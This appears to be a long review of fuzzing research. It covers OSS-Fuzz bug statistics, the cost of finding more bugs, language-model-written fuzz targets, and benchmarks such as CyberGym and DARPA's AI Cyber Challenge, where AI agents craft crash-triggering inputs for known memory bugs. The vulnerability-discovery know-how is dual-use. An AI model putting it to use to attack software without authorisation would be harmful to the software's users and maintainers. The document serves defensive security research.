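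The difference comes mainly from how each team dated the bugs' introduction. Ding and Le Goues used the end of ClusterFuzz's bisection window. For the binutils bug, that is 19 December, about 22 days before the report. ClusterFuzz can bisect only over builds it has, so this method is poorly suited to bugs older than the project's enrolment. Keller and colleagues instead found the code change that fixed each bug, then used the project's version history to see when the affected lines had last been edited. By this method, 47% of the bugs were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report.

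Five days is therefore a reasonable estimate of how quickly OSS-Fuzz catches a new mistake in code it already tests, and 324 days is closer to the age of the bugs it finds overall. Neither figure is exact, partly because Keller and colleagues could calculate a lifespan for only 8,048 of their 44,102 reports. If a developer had worked around a bug instead of correcting it, the method probably identified the wrong change as the bug's source. Both figures also leave out bugs that nobody has found, which may have existed for much longer.

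### Discovery slows down

A newly enrolled project usually has a backlog. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects, each with at least 365 coverage reports. In 36% of the projects, the first session found a bug. The second session found one in 20%, and by the 26th the rate had fallen below 5%. After that it stayed at around 2%, even after thousands of sessions. (They counted sessions from build logs, so a session isn't a fixed amount of computing.)

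Keller and colleagues also found a decline, with OSS-Fuzz finding fewer bugs over time in 94.6% of the 562 projects. When they left out bugs older than the project's enrolment, the share with a downward trend fell to 51.9%, about what chance alone would produce. Fuzzing evidently clears a backlog of old bugs, but there is little sign here that developers learn from it to make fewer new mistakes, although growing projects have more code in which to make them.

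The steady 2% probably reflects new code. Shirai and colleagues could match 5,465 reports to coverage data from the same version of the code. Coverage had risen in 52% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 21% of those that didn't. It had fallen in 28% of the sessions that found a bug and 18% of those that didn't. They suggest that coverage often falls after large additions to the code, which the saved inputs don't yet reach.

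They also conclude that continuous fuzzing steadily increases coverage, but the evidence is weaker. Median coverage across all projects rises with the number of sessions, with a correlation of 0.96, but the median correlation within individual projects is 0.006. Only projects that enrolled early have reached 2,000 sessions, so part of the overall rise may come from changes in which projects are included. In the encryption library mbedtls, the correlation was −0.99. Its fuzz targets executed about the same number of lines throughout, while the library kept growing.

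### The exponential cost of new bugs

Adding machines does little to offset the slowdown. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran libFuzzer and AFL on nearly 300 programs, 263 of them from OSS-Fuzz, using over four CPU-years. Doubling the machines lets a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found within a fixed time multiplies the number of machines needed.

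They give a hypothetical example in which Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. After it fixes those, finding another five in a month would take about 250 million machines. Each new bug requires roughly 2.5 times as many machines as the one before.

Their explanation treats fuzzing as drawing balls from an urn and putting them back. Each ball is an input, and its colour is the bug it triggers. If pᵢ is the chance that a single input triggers bug i, then the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

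S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is the chance that all n inputs miss bug i. Suppose a program has five bugs, each ten times rarer than the last, and the fuzzer tries 500 inputs a second:

| Chance that an input triggers the bug | Average wait, one machine | Average wait, ten machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
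| 1 in 100 million | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 in 10 billion | 231 days | 23 days |

Ten machines find each bug ten times sooner than one machine does. But in a month, one machine would probably find four of these five bugs and ten machines all five, only one more. The gain is this small because some of the bugs are much more likely to be found than others. If all five were equally rare, extra machines would soon find them all.

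Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by running ordinary experiments and dividing the times, so their "ten machines" means one fuzzer running ten times as fast. Real machines lose some effort in coordination, so finding new bugs would take even more of them. They also removed the OSS-Fuzz projects' seed corpora, many of which were already saturated. The urn formula strictly applies only to black-box fuzzers. Coverage-guided fuzzers followed the same pattern in most of the experiments, though on the XML library libxml2, AFL's coverage suddenly began to grow faster during a long run.

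The result also depends on the program, the fuzzer and the fuzz target staying the same. A new fuzz target can make it easy to find a bug that previously had no chance of being found, which helps much more than buying 2.5 times as many machines. This is one reason people are interested in having language models write fuzz targets.

### The chance that the next input finds something new

When a fuzzer has stopped finding anything, its user wants to know how likely the next input is to find something. A method called *Good–Turing estimation* estimates the chance that the next ball drawn from the urn will be a new colour. It divides the number of colours seen exactly once by the number of balls drawn.

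Suppose that 1,000 draws have produced ten colours that appeared only once. If one ball were set aside, its colour would be new to someone who had seen the other 999 only if it was one of those ten. That is 1% of the balls, so the next draw should have about a 1% chance of producing a new colour.

For a fuzzer, the colours can be branches of the program as well as bugs. After a day at 500 inputs a second, a fuzzer has run about 43 million inputs. If 43 branches have each been executed by exactly one of those inputs, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about one in a million. At that rate the fuzzer finds a new branch about every 33 minutes, so it is still making progress. If it found only one a month, the user might reasonably stop.

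This chance can also serve as a rough upper limit on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input reveals a bug when none have appeared so far, because an input that reveals a first bug also reveals something new. But the limit holds only if triggering a bug counts as a discovery even when the input reaches no new code. A count of new branches alone would miss a bug in code that the fuzzer already covers, such as Magma's libpng division bug.

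Coverage-guided fuzzers cause a further problem, because every input they save makes nearby discoveries more likely, so the odds of discovery change as they run. Shirai and colleagues cite work by Böhme and others showing that the earlier estimators significantly underestimate the residual risk for this reason. They also cite a later method that cut the error in predicting new coverage by up to a factor of ten.

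Even a perfect estimate would cover only this fuzzer running these fuzz targets. An attacker may use a different tool or read the source code. The estimate also excludes bugs in code that no fuzz target calls.

### Bugs that survived years of fuzzing

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes several vulnerabilities in projects long enrolled in OSS-Fuzz. GStreamer, the multimedia framework used by the GNOME desktop, had been fuzzed continuously for seven years when one of the company's security researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had two active fuzz targets, which covered about 19% of its code. OpenSSL, by comparison, had 139 fuzz targets.

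The causes in other projects were different:

| Software | What OSS-Fuzz missed | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evince, a document viewer | A flaw in the library DjVuLibre that let a malicious file take over the computer | OSS-Fuzz tested Evince's PDF library, Poppler, but its build left out DjVuLibre |
| Exiv2, an image metadata library | Two vulnerabilities reported in 2025 | People fuzzing media formats concentrate on code that reads files and neglect code that writes them |
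| libxml2 | An integer overflow | The input must be larger than 2 GB, while AFL, for example, stops at 1 MB |
| Poppler | A counter that wraps round to zero after about 4.3 billion steps | The demonstration took 12 hours, and fuzzers usually allow well under a second per input |

More computing time would not have fixed any of these unless someone had also changed the fuzz targets, the build or the limits. libwebp was different because the search itself had failed.

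Some flaws don't make a program fail. When Keller and colleagues compared OSS-Fuzz's reports with the CVEs of the same projects, they found no crash types corresponding to faulty authentication, missing encryption or wrongly granted privileges. A program that lets in a user with the wrong password keeps running normally, so a fuzzer needs a specially written check to detect the flaw. They also calculate that only 9.2% of the OSS-Fuzz reports resembled a CVE from the same project, and take this as evidence that fuzzing is far from comprehensive. But that is a percentage of the fuzzers' finds, many of which were timeouts and other minor faults. The share of CVEs that fuzzing could have caught would be more informative, but it can't be worked out from the 9.2%.

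Sometimes OSS-Fuzz isn't testing a project's current code, because it can't produce new fuzz targets when the build fails. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of OSS-Fuzz projects currently fail to build. One Java project, jimfs, stopped building because it had updated a code-checking tool to a version that needed Java 21, while OSS-Fuzz was using Java 17. Platform maintainers and project developers often don't know each other's systems well enough to repair such problems. Zhao and colleagues built an AI agent that repaired 62 of 128 reproducible failures. Maintainers have accepted 29 of its patches, including three for failures that had lasted over a year.

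Fuzz targets can also degrade while the build still works. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) found that about 5% of them lose more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. A developer who assumes that Google is maintaining the fuzzing can mistake either a degraded fuzz target or a broken build for a long run without bugs.

### A record without a control group

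Benchmarks rarely include build failures, fuzz blockers or reported bugs that nobody fixes, because researchers prepare the programs beforehand and nobody has to act on the results. OSS-Fuzz is much better evidence of whether fuzzing is useful to busy developers over several years. The median fix time of 5.3 days suggests that they take most of the reports seriously.

It is harder to say how much safer OSS-Fuzz has made the projects, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Keller and colleagues found that the bugs they studied had a median lifespan of 324 days, compared with 438 days for security bugs in an earlier study, and suggest that OSS-Fuzz has helped to shorten the lifespan of bugs. But the two studies covered different projects and kinds of bug, and bugs that a fuzzer can find may be the ones that people notice sooner anyway.

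ImageMagick and its offshoot GraphicsMagick, two image-processing tools, provide something closer to a before-and-after comparison. People had already fuzzed and audited both widely, and one experienced fuzzer user thought no trivial bugs remained. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours of each tool's enrolment in 2017 and 2018, and went on to find more than 425. This is good evidence that OSS-Fuzz added to earlier efforts, at least for these two projects.

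The enrolled projects are not typical of open-source software. OSS-Fuzz's acceptance criteria, quoted on Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, favour established projects that many people depend on and that process untrusted data. Someone also has to want the project enrolled and write its fuzz targets. Shirai and colleagues note that such projects probably have better testing and review than most, so fuzzing an ordinary project might turn up more bugs.

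Differences between enrolled projects are just as hard to interpret. A project with few reports may have careful developers, poor fuzz targets or a broken build. ClusterFuzz gives more computing time to fuzz targets that are still finding new coverage, so two projects with equally good fuzz targets can get different amounts of testing. With Magma, researchers can run every fuzzer on the same program for the same number of hours, and the maintainers know which bugs they put in. Nobody has a list of the bugs that remain in OSS-Fuzz's 1,300 or so projects, so its 63,000 reports aren't enough to calculate a miss rate.

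## What did fuzz targets written by language models add?

In August 2023, OSS-Fuzz's fuzz targets reached only about 30% of the average project's code, according to Google (2023). Reaching more code meant writing more targets, which takes some knowledge of the library, and many maintainers are volunteers. Google therefore tried having language models write the targets.

In an early success, generated targets raised the line coverage of tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML, from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that matching this by hand would take a person at least a day, and that doing the same for every OSS-Fuzz project would take several years of work.

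### How OSS-Fuzz-Gen works

Google released its software, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, in January 2024. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes a later version, which automates most of what a developer would do:

1. An analysis tool called Fuzz Introspector picks out code that existing targets barely test.
2. OSS-Fuzz-Gen prompts a language model to write a target for one function. The prompt includes the function's source code, the code that calls it, the relevant type definitions and any existing unit tests.
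3. It compiles the target. If this fails, it sends the compiler's errors back to the model and asks for a correction.
4. It runs the target briefly. An instant crash usually means the target is wrong, so the model gets a chance to fix it. One target for SQLite crashed because it opened a table that didn't exist, and the model added code to create the table.
5. It runs the target for longer and asks the model whether each crash comes from the target or from the project.
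6. It measures how many lines the new target covers that the human-written ones don't.

In 2024 people still reviewed the model's verdicts on crashes, because Google wasn't yet confident enough to report bugs without a human check.

### A working target and a faulty one

Suppose a library has a function `parse_config`, which reads a piece of text. Its documentation says the text must end with a zero byte, the usual way to mark the end of a string in C. A fuzzer's inputs are plain arrays of bytes with no such marker, so a correct target copies the input and adds one:

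```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char *text = malloc(size + 1);
    if (text == NULL) return 0;
    memcpy(text, data, size);
    text[size] = '\0';              // the marker the library requires
    config *c = parse_config(text);
    if (c != NULL) free_config(c);
    free(text);
    return 0;
}
```

A faulty target passes the input straight to the library:

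```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    config *c = parse_config((const char *)data);
    if (c != NULL) free_config(c);
    return 0;
}
```

Both versions compile, call the right function and gain coverage. But in the faulty one, `parse_config` reads past the end of the input while searching for a zero byte. AddressSanitizer then reports an error inside the library, although the mistake is in the fuzz target and no program that follows the documentation could trigger the crash.

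Crashes caused by a faulty target can be hard to recognise. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated target for the video library libaom that chose at random between two image formats but always allocated memory for the smaller one. When it chose the larger format, the program crashed several calls deep in libaom's encoder, which looked just like a bug in the encoder. PromeFuzz, another target generator, asked a language model to judge the crash from the stack trace and a summary of the library's rules, and wrongly classed it as a bug in libaom.

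### What Google found

Google has published results from three stages of the project:

| Date | Result | Number attempted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | Coverage gains of 1.5% to 31% | Not stated |
| January 2024 | Targets that added some coverage in 160 projects | 297 projects, over 1,300 test cases |
| November 2024 | New coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, over 370,000 lines in total, and 26 vulnerabilities | Not stated |

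The best-known find is CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in OpenSSL that lets the program read and write outside its allotted memory. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix a month later. Google believes the flaw was about two decades old and that no existing human-written target could have found it. In 2023, a model-written target rediscovered another OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2022-3602, in code that no target had previously covered.

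The 26 vulnerabilities are few compared with the 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix by then, but they came from projects that had already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing.

One of the bugs was in the data-format library cJSON, in a function that already had its own human-written target. Google points out that a function can behave differently with other settings, even if a fuzzer has already covered its lines.

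The posts leave out the number of targets OSS-Fuzz-Gen wrote, the machine time it used and the number of crashes that people dismissed as false. We therefore can't work out how many targets or machine hours it took to find each bug.

The coverage figures also need care. The largest gain was in oneDNN, a library for neural networks, where coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434, or about 7,000%. Ecosyste.ms' *oss-fuzz-gen*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists oneDNN as having only 210 lines in total, because Google counted only the code that the human-written targets compiled. The new targets brought in much more of the library, so the percentage mostly reflects how little the old targets included. In the same table, the language interpreter mruby gained 34,493 lines from zero, which could mean that Google had no coverage data for the old target.

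### Targets that run but test very little

A correct target can still leave important code untested. Lyu and colleagues give an example from the compression library zlib. The target sets up a data stream and calls `deflate`, the main compression function, but it never supplies the optional gzip header, so the code that handles the header never runs. Trying more inputs can't fix this, because the missing step is in the target. A tool that only checks which functions the target calls would still count `deflate` as covered.

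Language models also produce targets that don't test the library. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model couldn't work out how to use a function, it sometimes wrote a fake function with the same name. The target then compiled and ran, but the fuzzer was testing the fake instead of the library. Given minimal information about the project, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote targets that passed the usual checks for 61 of 85 functions, but 24 of those targets contained fakes. Telling models how other code used the function helped some of them avoid this, but DeepSeek still produced 23 fakes.

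Yang and colleagues therefore used stricter criteria for their main comparison. A successful target had to:

- call the real function and contain no fake version of it
- compile and run for 60 seconds without crashing
- gain coverage during the run
- pass tests of whether it used the function correctly.

The 60-second rule has a cost, because it also rejects a good target that finds a real bug in its first minute.

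Yang and colleagues took 243 functions from OSS-Fuzz-Gen's benchmark, one per project, and gave each method three attempts at each function. All the methods used GPT-5 mini, except perhaps Sherpa, which hands the whole job to a general coding agent. HarnessAgent is Yang and colleagues' improved system, and LLM4FDG is an earlier research pipeline.

| Method | Functions with a successful target | Cost of the model |
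| --- | --- | --- |
| HarnessAgent | 202 | $35.73 |
| LLM4FDG | 159 | $9.86 |
| Model given only error messages | 137 | $13.78 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 133 | $6.46 |
| Sherpa | 56 | Not given |

OSS-Fuzz-Gen did no better than the same model given only error messages. This suggests that the project information it collects added little here, although OSS-Fuzz-Gen also cost less than half as much to run. HarnessAgent's main advantage is that its model can look up definitions and header files on demand, while OSS-Fuzz-Gen supplies a fixed selection.

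Yang and colleagues then fuzzed the targets for an hour each and measured coverage only inside the function under test, because a target's setup code can add a lot of coverage by itself. They reset the coverage counters when the program entered that function and read them when it left. By this measure, 75% of HarnessAgent's targets gained coverage in the right function. Another 12.5% never reached the function, even though their code contained a call to it. If the 75% figure applies to the 202 successes, only about 150 of the 243 functions got a target that gained coverage inside them.

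### A comparison with human-written targets

*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes four requirements for a good fuzz target. The target's own code should have no bugs. It should follow the library's rules, for example by calling functions in the right order. It should use the library's public functions, since a crash in an internal function may be impossible to cause from outside. And it should reach code where a memory error could occur.

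Their system, QuartetFuzz, checks these requirements before fuzzing starts. A language model reads the target it has just written, guesses which rules the target may break, and creates inputs to test those guesses.

They compared it with OSS-Fuzz-Gen and PromeFuzz on 100 functions that already had good human-written targets, which they hid from the tools. Every tool used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had five tries at building each target. They ran each target ten times for ten minutes with no seeds. They call a target *productive* if it builds and covers some code.

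| Targets | Productive, out of 100 | Average line coverage | Cost per target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | 100 | 17.7% | – |
| QuartetFuzz | 96 | 17.7% | $1.65 |
| PromeFuzz | 74 | 12.5% | $1.98 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 64 | 10.8% | $2.43 |

The averages count each unproductive target as zero. Leaving those out gives line coverage of about 17% for both OSS-Fuzz-Gen and PromeFuzz and 18% for QuartetFuzz, so most of the gap comes from targets that failed completely. (The tools failed on different functions, so this is only a rough comparison.)

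QuartetFuzz's tie with the human-written targets is impressive, but the conditions were fairly favourable. Sheng and colleagues chose public functions that people had already managed to fuzz, whereas OSS-Fuzz-Gen is meant to reach code that nobody has fuzzed. The human-written targets are also public, so they may have been in the model's training data. PromeFuzz normally works on a whole library, so Sheng and colleagues had to modify it to work on single functions.

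Human-written targets can be faulty too. Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to check 586 of them from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects. It flagged 53 as faulty, and maintainers have confirmed 45. One target for HarfBuzz, the text-layout library, was testing the bytes of a memory address instead of the fuzzer's input. Correcting one character raised its coverage about 29-fold. An OpenSSL target called functions in the wrong order, and fixing it exposed a memory error more than 25 years old. The audit probably missed other faulty targets.

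### How many of the crashes are false?

Published rates of false crashes range from about 5% to over 99%, largely because researchers count at different stages:

| Generator | What was counted | Share judged false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuartetFuzz | 42 reports sent to maintainers | 5% |
| PromptFuzz | 44 crashes after deduplication | 14% or 32% |
| QuartetFuzz | 81 crashes while it was checking its targets | 54% |
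| HarnessAgent | 58 crashes in 11 projects | 74% |
| CKGFuzzer | 199 "unique" crashes | 84% |

PromptFuzz has two false-positive rates because eight crashes, in which the library failed to handle a null pointer, may or may not count as false positives. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023) leaves them out, which gives the lower rate. *CKGFuzzer* (2024) instead counts every doubtful crash as a false positive caused by the fuzz target.

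QuartetFuzz's 54% includes crashes from inputs that it designed to break its own targets, so a high rate at that stage partly shows that the checks work. The 5% covers only reports that passed those checks, and it counts 11 reports still awaiting a decision as correct. Maintainers rejected two of the 31 reports they had decided on, or 6%.

Estimates of how many of PromeFuzz's crashes are real bugs vary widely. According to Sheng and colleagues, PromeFuzz's developers reported 2.7% before filtering and 89.7% after a language model had screened the crashes. Lyu and colleagues, who built a competing tool, measured 0.32% in their own tests. The libraries and counting rules may have differed, but a gap that large suggests the screening works much less well on unfamiliar libraries.

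The false-crash rate matters to maintainers because someone has to investigate each report. When Sheng and colleagues wrote to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about generated targets, 58% never replied. Those that did worried mainly about false reports, because earlier automated tools had sent them so many.

### Confirmed bugs

Confirmed bugs are the most direct evidence that generated targets are useful. HarnessAgent ran 1,854 targets for an hour each and found 15 bugs in 11 projects, or about one bug for every 124 targets. There were also nearly three false crashes for each real bug.

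QuartetFuzz's 115 targets across 23 projects ran for ten hours each and led to 42 bug reports. Maintainers have fixed or confirmed 29 of them. The two records aren't directly comparable, because the projects and running times differed and QuartetFuzz covered only the five most promising features in each project.

Confirmation also depends on who receives the report. In 12 of QuartetFuzz's 23 projects, the team was working with the maintainers or its sponsor had asked for the test. Maintainers of those projects confirmed or fixed 22 of 24 reports, compared with seven of 18 for the other projects. All 11 undecided reports were in the second group, so the difference probably reflects slow replies more than worse bugs.

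Adding more targets doesn't necessarily find more bugs. QuartetFuzz's first five targets in each of five projects found ten bugs in total. Sheng and colleagues then ran the next five in each project for the same length of time. These 25 extra targets found no new memory errors, only two cases of a program running out of memory.

FuzzAgent, built by Lyu and colleagues, found the most bugs of these research tools, with 102 new ones in 20 libraries. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them, and the model cost averaged $3.17 per library. FuzzAgent also covered 45% more branches than OSS-Fuzz's human-written targets and 191% more than OSS-Fuzz-Gen's. Used by themselves, OSS-Fuzz-Gen's targets therefore covered only about half as many branches as the human-written ones. This is consistent with Google's results, which count only the lines that generated targets add to existing coverage,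 because targets that cover less overall can still reach new lines.

### What caused the gains?

A new bug found with a generated target could be due to the model, the surrounding software, the fuzzer, the seeds or more machine time.

Machine time alone probably doesn't explain the discovery of the OpenSSL flaw if, as Google says, the old targets couldn't have found it. But Google compared the new target only with existing ones, and a person asked to write a target for the same function might have found the flaw too. Part of the credit therefore belongs to Fuzz Introspector, which finds neglected code without using a language model. The model's contribution was to make it easy to write targets for hundreds of projects.

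Sheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Gemini 3.1 Flash, which they treat as a weaker model, reduced the number of productive targets from 96 to 89. Keeping Sonnet but replacing most of QuartetFuzz's tools with a written checklist reduced the number to 79. When they removed only the self-testing step, 12 targets still compiled and ran but never reached the intended function, so counting successful builds would not have revealed the problem.

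The effects of the model and the tools also depend on each other. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-Coder each succeeded on about 40% of C++ functions at the first attempt with only error messages to work from. With HarnessAgent's tools, GPT-5 mini reached 61% and Qwen3-Coder 48%. Some models use the tools much better than others, so no fixed share of the gain can be attributed to the model.

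Seeds can also affect whether a target finds bugs. Sheng and colleagues reran 14 QuartetFuzz targets that had found nothing, this time with generated seeds, and found five more bugs. The rerun also gave the targets more fuzzing time, which may explain some of the new bugs.

A better experiment would pick a set of neglected functions in advance and give four groups the same machine time, fuzzer, sanitizers and starting seeds:

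| Fuzz targets used | What the comparison with the row above would show |
| --- | --- |
| Existing targets only | – |
| Existing targets plus new ones written without a language model | The value of reaching neglected code |
| Existing targets plus new ones from a model given only error messages | The value of the model |
| Existing targets plus new ones from the full system | The value of the extra information and tools |

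Comparing the first group with its own results before the experiment would show what the extra machine time achieves. The second group could use targets written by people or by an older kind of generator. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind, the automatic mode of the Java fuzzer Jazzer. The researchers also tried to include OSS-Fuzz-Gen but couldn't get it to produce working Java targets.

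Researchers would have to repeat the writing of the targets as well as the fuzzing, because a model can write a good target on one attempt and a useless one on the next. OSS-Fuzz-Gen succeeded on 41% of the functions in Yang and colleagues' benchmark after one attempt and 55% after three. Fuzzing a single generated target ten times measures the randomness in the fuzzer but not in the model.

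## How are bugs found by fuzzers used to test AI agents?

An OSS-Fuzz report includes most of what an evaluator needs to test an AI agent: a real bug, an input that triggers it, and a stretch of the project's history that should contain the fix. But getting an old version of the program to compile again is hard. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried OSS-Fuzz's reproduction tool on 100 randomly chosen bugs, and it worked for 37. It failed on all 24 bugs in projects with five or more components.

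ImageMagick, for example, relies on 15 separate components. The official tool restores the right version of ImageMagick but leaves the other components at their current versions, so the old and new code are often incompatible.

ARVO is a collection of old OSS-Fuzz bugs that anyone can rebuild and trigger with a single command. To add a bug, its software goes through these steps:

1. Take a report that OSS-Fuzz has labelled as reproducible, fixed and probably relevant to security.
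2. Set the project and all its dependencies to the versions in use at the time.
3. Replace any download addresses that no longer work.
4. Build the faulty and fixed versions and run the saved input on both. Keep the bug only if the first crashes and the second doesn't.
5. Bisect the history between the two versions to find the change that stopped the crash.

The collection has 6,138 entries from 311 projects, or 69% of the 8,921 reports that the team started with. In the earlier sample, ARVO rebuilt 81 of 100. Mei and colleagues attribute the lower rate on the full set mainly to unfinished work, since some projects take hours to compile and bisection compiles them repeatedly. Not all entries are distinct bugs, as 1,550 share a fix with another entry, which leaves about 4,600 fixes.

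Rebuilding the bugs also exposed errors in OSS-Fuzz's records. Mei and colleagues identified 1,519 faulty reports. In more than 300 of them, OSS-Fuzz had marked the bug as fixed, but the input still crashed the newest version of the program. In one case, OSS-Fuzz recorded an edit to a README file as the fix for a buffer overflow, and the real fix came nearly two years later. ARVO identifies the correct fix about 89% of the time. When it is wrong, it has usually picked a change that stopped the crash without removing the bug. Klees and colleagues encountered the same problem with cxxfilt.

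### A CyberGym task

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned such bugs into 1,507 tasks for AI agents, from 188 projects. ARVO supplied 1,368 of them, and the other 139 are more recent. In the main version of the test, the agent gets the faulty program's source code, typically several hundred thousand lines, and a description of the bug with a median length of 24 words. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix. The agent must produce a proof-of-concept input. It can test inputs on the faulty program, but it doesn't get the fixed version.

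One description was of a bug in `ReadMNGImage`, a function that reads MNG files (an animated relative of PNG). The bug appears when the file's `mng_LOOP` section is shorter than five bytes. An agent running on GPT-4.1 searched the source code for the function and worked out the section's layout. It found a sample MNG file and installed a missing tool to look at the file's bytes. It then wrote a file with a valid signature and a section that was too short, but the program didn't crash. After the agent added a zero byte, AddressSanitizer reported a read past the end of a buffer.

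To grade the file, CyberGym runs it on both versions of the program:

| Faulty version | Fixed version | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No crash | Either | Failure |
| Crash | No crash | Success |
| Crash | Crash | Failure, even if the input reveals another real bug |

This grading rule applies the one-fix definition of a bug. Because CyberGym starts from a known fix, it needs only two versions of each program, not the hundreds that Klees and colleagues built for cxxfilt.

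Agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version too, as in the last row of the table. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version of the program, and Wang and colleagues traced them by hand to nine previously unknown bugs. They also found 18 cases in which the agent had triggered the right bug but the developers' fix was incomplete. These correct answers had counted as failures under the rule, so the team replaced the fixed version in those tasks with a later one.

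To succeed, an agent only has to make a sanitizer report an error. The tasks include both null dereferences and buffer overflows, and an agent gets the same credit for either. A high score therefore shows that an agent can trigger known memory errors, but not that it can exploit them.

### From 18% to 83%

In the first tests, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, succeeding on 17.9% of the tasks with one run of up to 100 steps at each. Running the whole benchmark typically cost about $3,000, or $2 a task. The amount of reasoning mattered a lot for some models. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning.

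Scores have risen quickly since then. Tech Jack Solutions, which collects published CyberGym results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 51%, Sonnet 4.6 at 65% and Opus 4.8 at 67%. The highest score it lists is 83.1%, which Anthropic reported in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Tech Jack Solutions warns that the set-ups differ, so some of the rise may come from better agent software or larger budgets, but the rise from 18% to 83% is much too large for these to explain all of it.

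Running only one attempt per task is less of a problem here than in the single-trial fuzzer comparisons that Klees and colleagues criticised, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over so many tasks. At a score of 18%, chance should move the total by no more than about two percentage points in either direction. On the 300-task subset, the margin is closer to five points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

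Luck is harder to rule out when researchers combine results. Wang and colleagues ran four agent programs, all using GPT-4.1, and found that together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. They take this as evidence that the agents complement each other. But running one agent four times would also solve more tasks than running it once, so testing this explanation requires comparing the four agents with four runs of one agent.

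Errors in the tasks matter more as scores approach 100%. Mythos Preview failed about 255 tasks. Wang and colleagues automatically filtered out uninformative descriptions, and the filter's precision was 96% in a human check of 300 cases. If 4% of all the descriptions are inadequate, those roughly 60 tasks could account for nearly a quarter of the failures.

In a harder version of the test, which leaves out the description, the agent's success rate with GPT-4.1 fell to 3.5%. This understates how often the agent found something, because it got credit only for the intended bug. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) instead extends the task to cover finding the bug, producing the proof-of-concept input and writing the patch. The benchmark has 920 bugs from 139 projects.

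### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, tested AI systems on bugs planted in real projects. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results using the organisers' data in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

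The organisers drew 48 scored challenges from 24 OSS-Fuzz projects, all with ready-made fuzz targets. They excluded five other challenges from scoring because those had no fuzz targets. In 16 of the 48, a system had to search the whole project. In the other 32, it had to examine a particular code change, which narrowed the search.

Systems earned points for four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Points |
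| --- | --- |
| An input that triggers a bug | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes it and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning from a code-analysis tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the findings about one bug | −7 to 7 |

The points for inputs, patches and verdicts fell by up to half as the deadline approached, and a system with many wrong submissions lost part of its total. Theori's system came third, but would have come second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points. The rules did not reward the number of crashes. One system, Lacrosse, submitted over 1,200 inputs for a single planted bug, and its inputs earned 1.5 points in total.

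Together the competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The winner, Team Atlanta, found 43 and correctly patched 31, according to its own report, *ATLANTIS* (2025). Even planted bugs were hard to count. The slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave the total as 70, which made the share found 77%. The organisers later corrected the total to 63, which raised the share to 86%, although the number of bugs found stayed at 54.

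Five of the 63 were overflows in one function of shadowsocks, a network proxy, and differed only in their line numbers. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one bug and earned fewer points. Some systems fixed all five with one patch, so a strict rule of one bug per fix might well have counted them as one too.

To find out how much of this required AI, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same fuzz targets, with 16 cores and up to six hours for each. They combined the finds from three runs:

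| | C | Java | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted bugs | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by ordinary fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by fuzzing, found by at least one team | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Over half the bugs therefore didn't need a language model. The organisers had made some of them easy on purpose, to test patching and deduplication. The 22 bugs in the third row are better evidence of what AI added, although 15 of them were in challenges that pointed the system to a code change.

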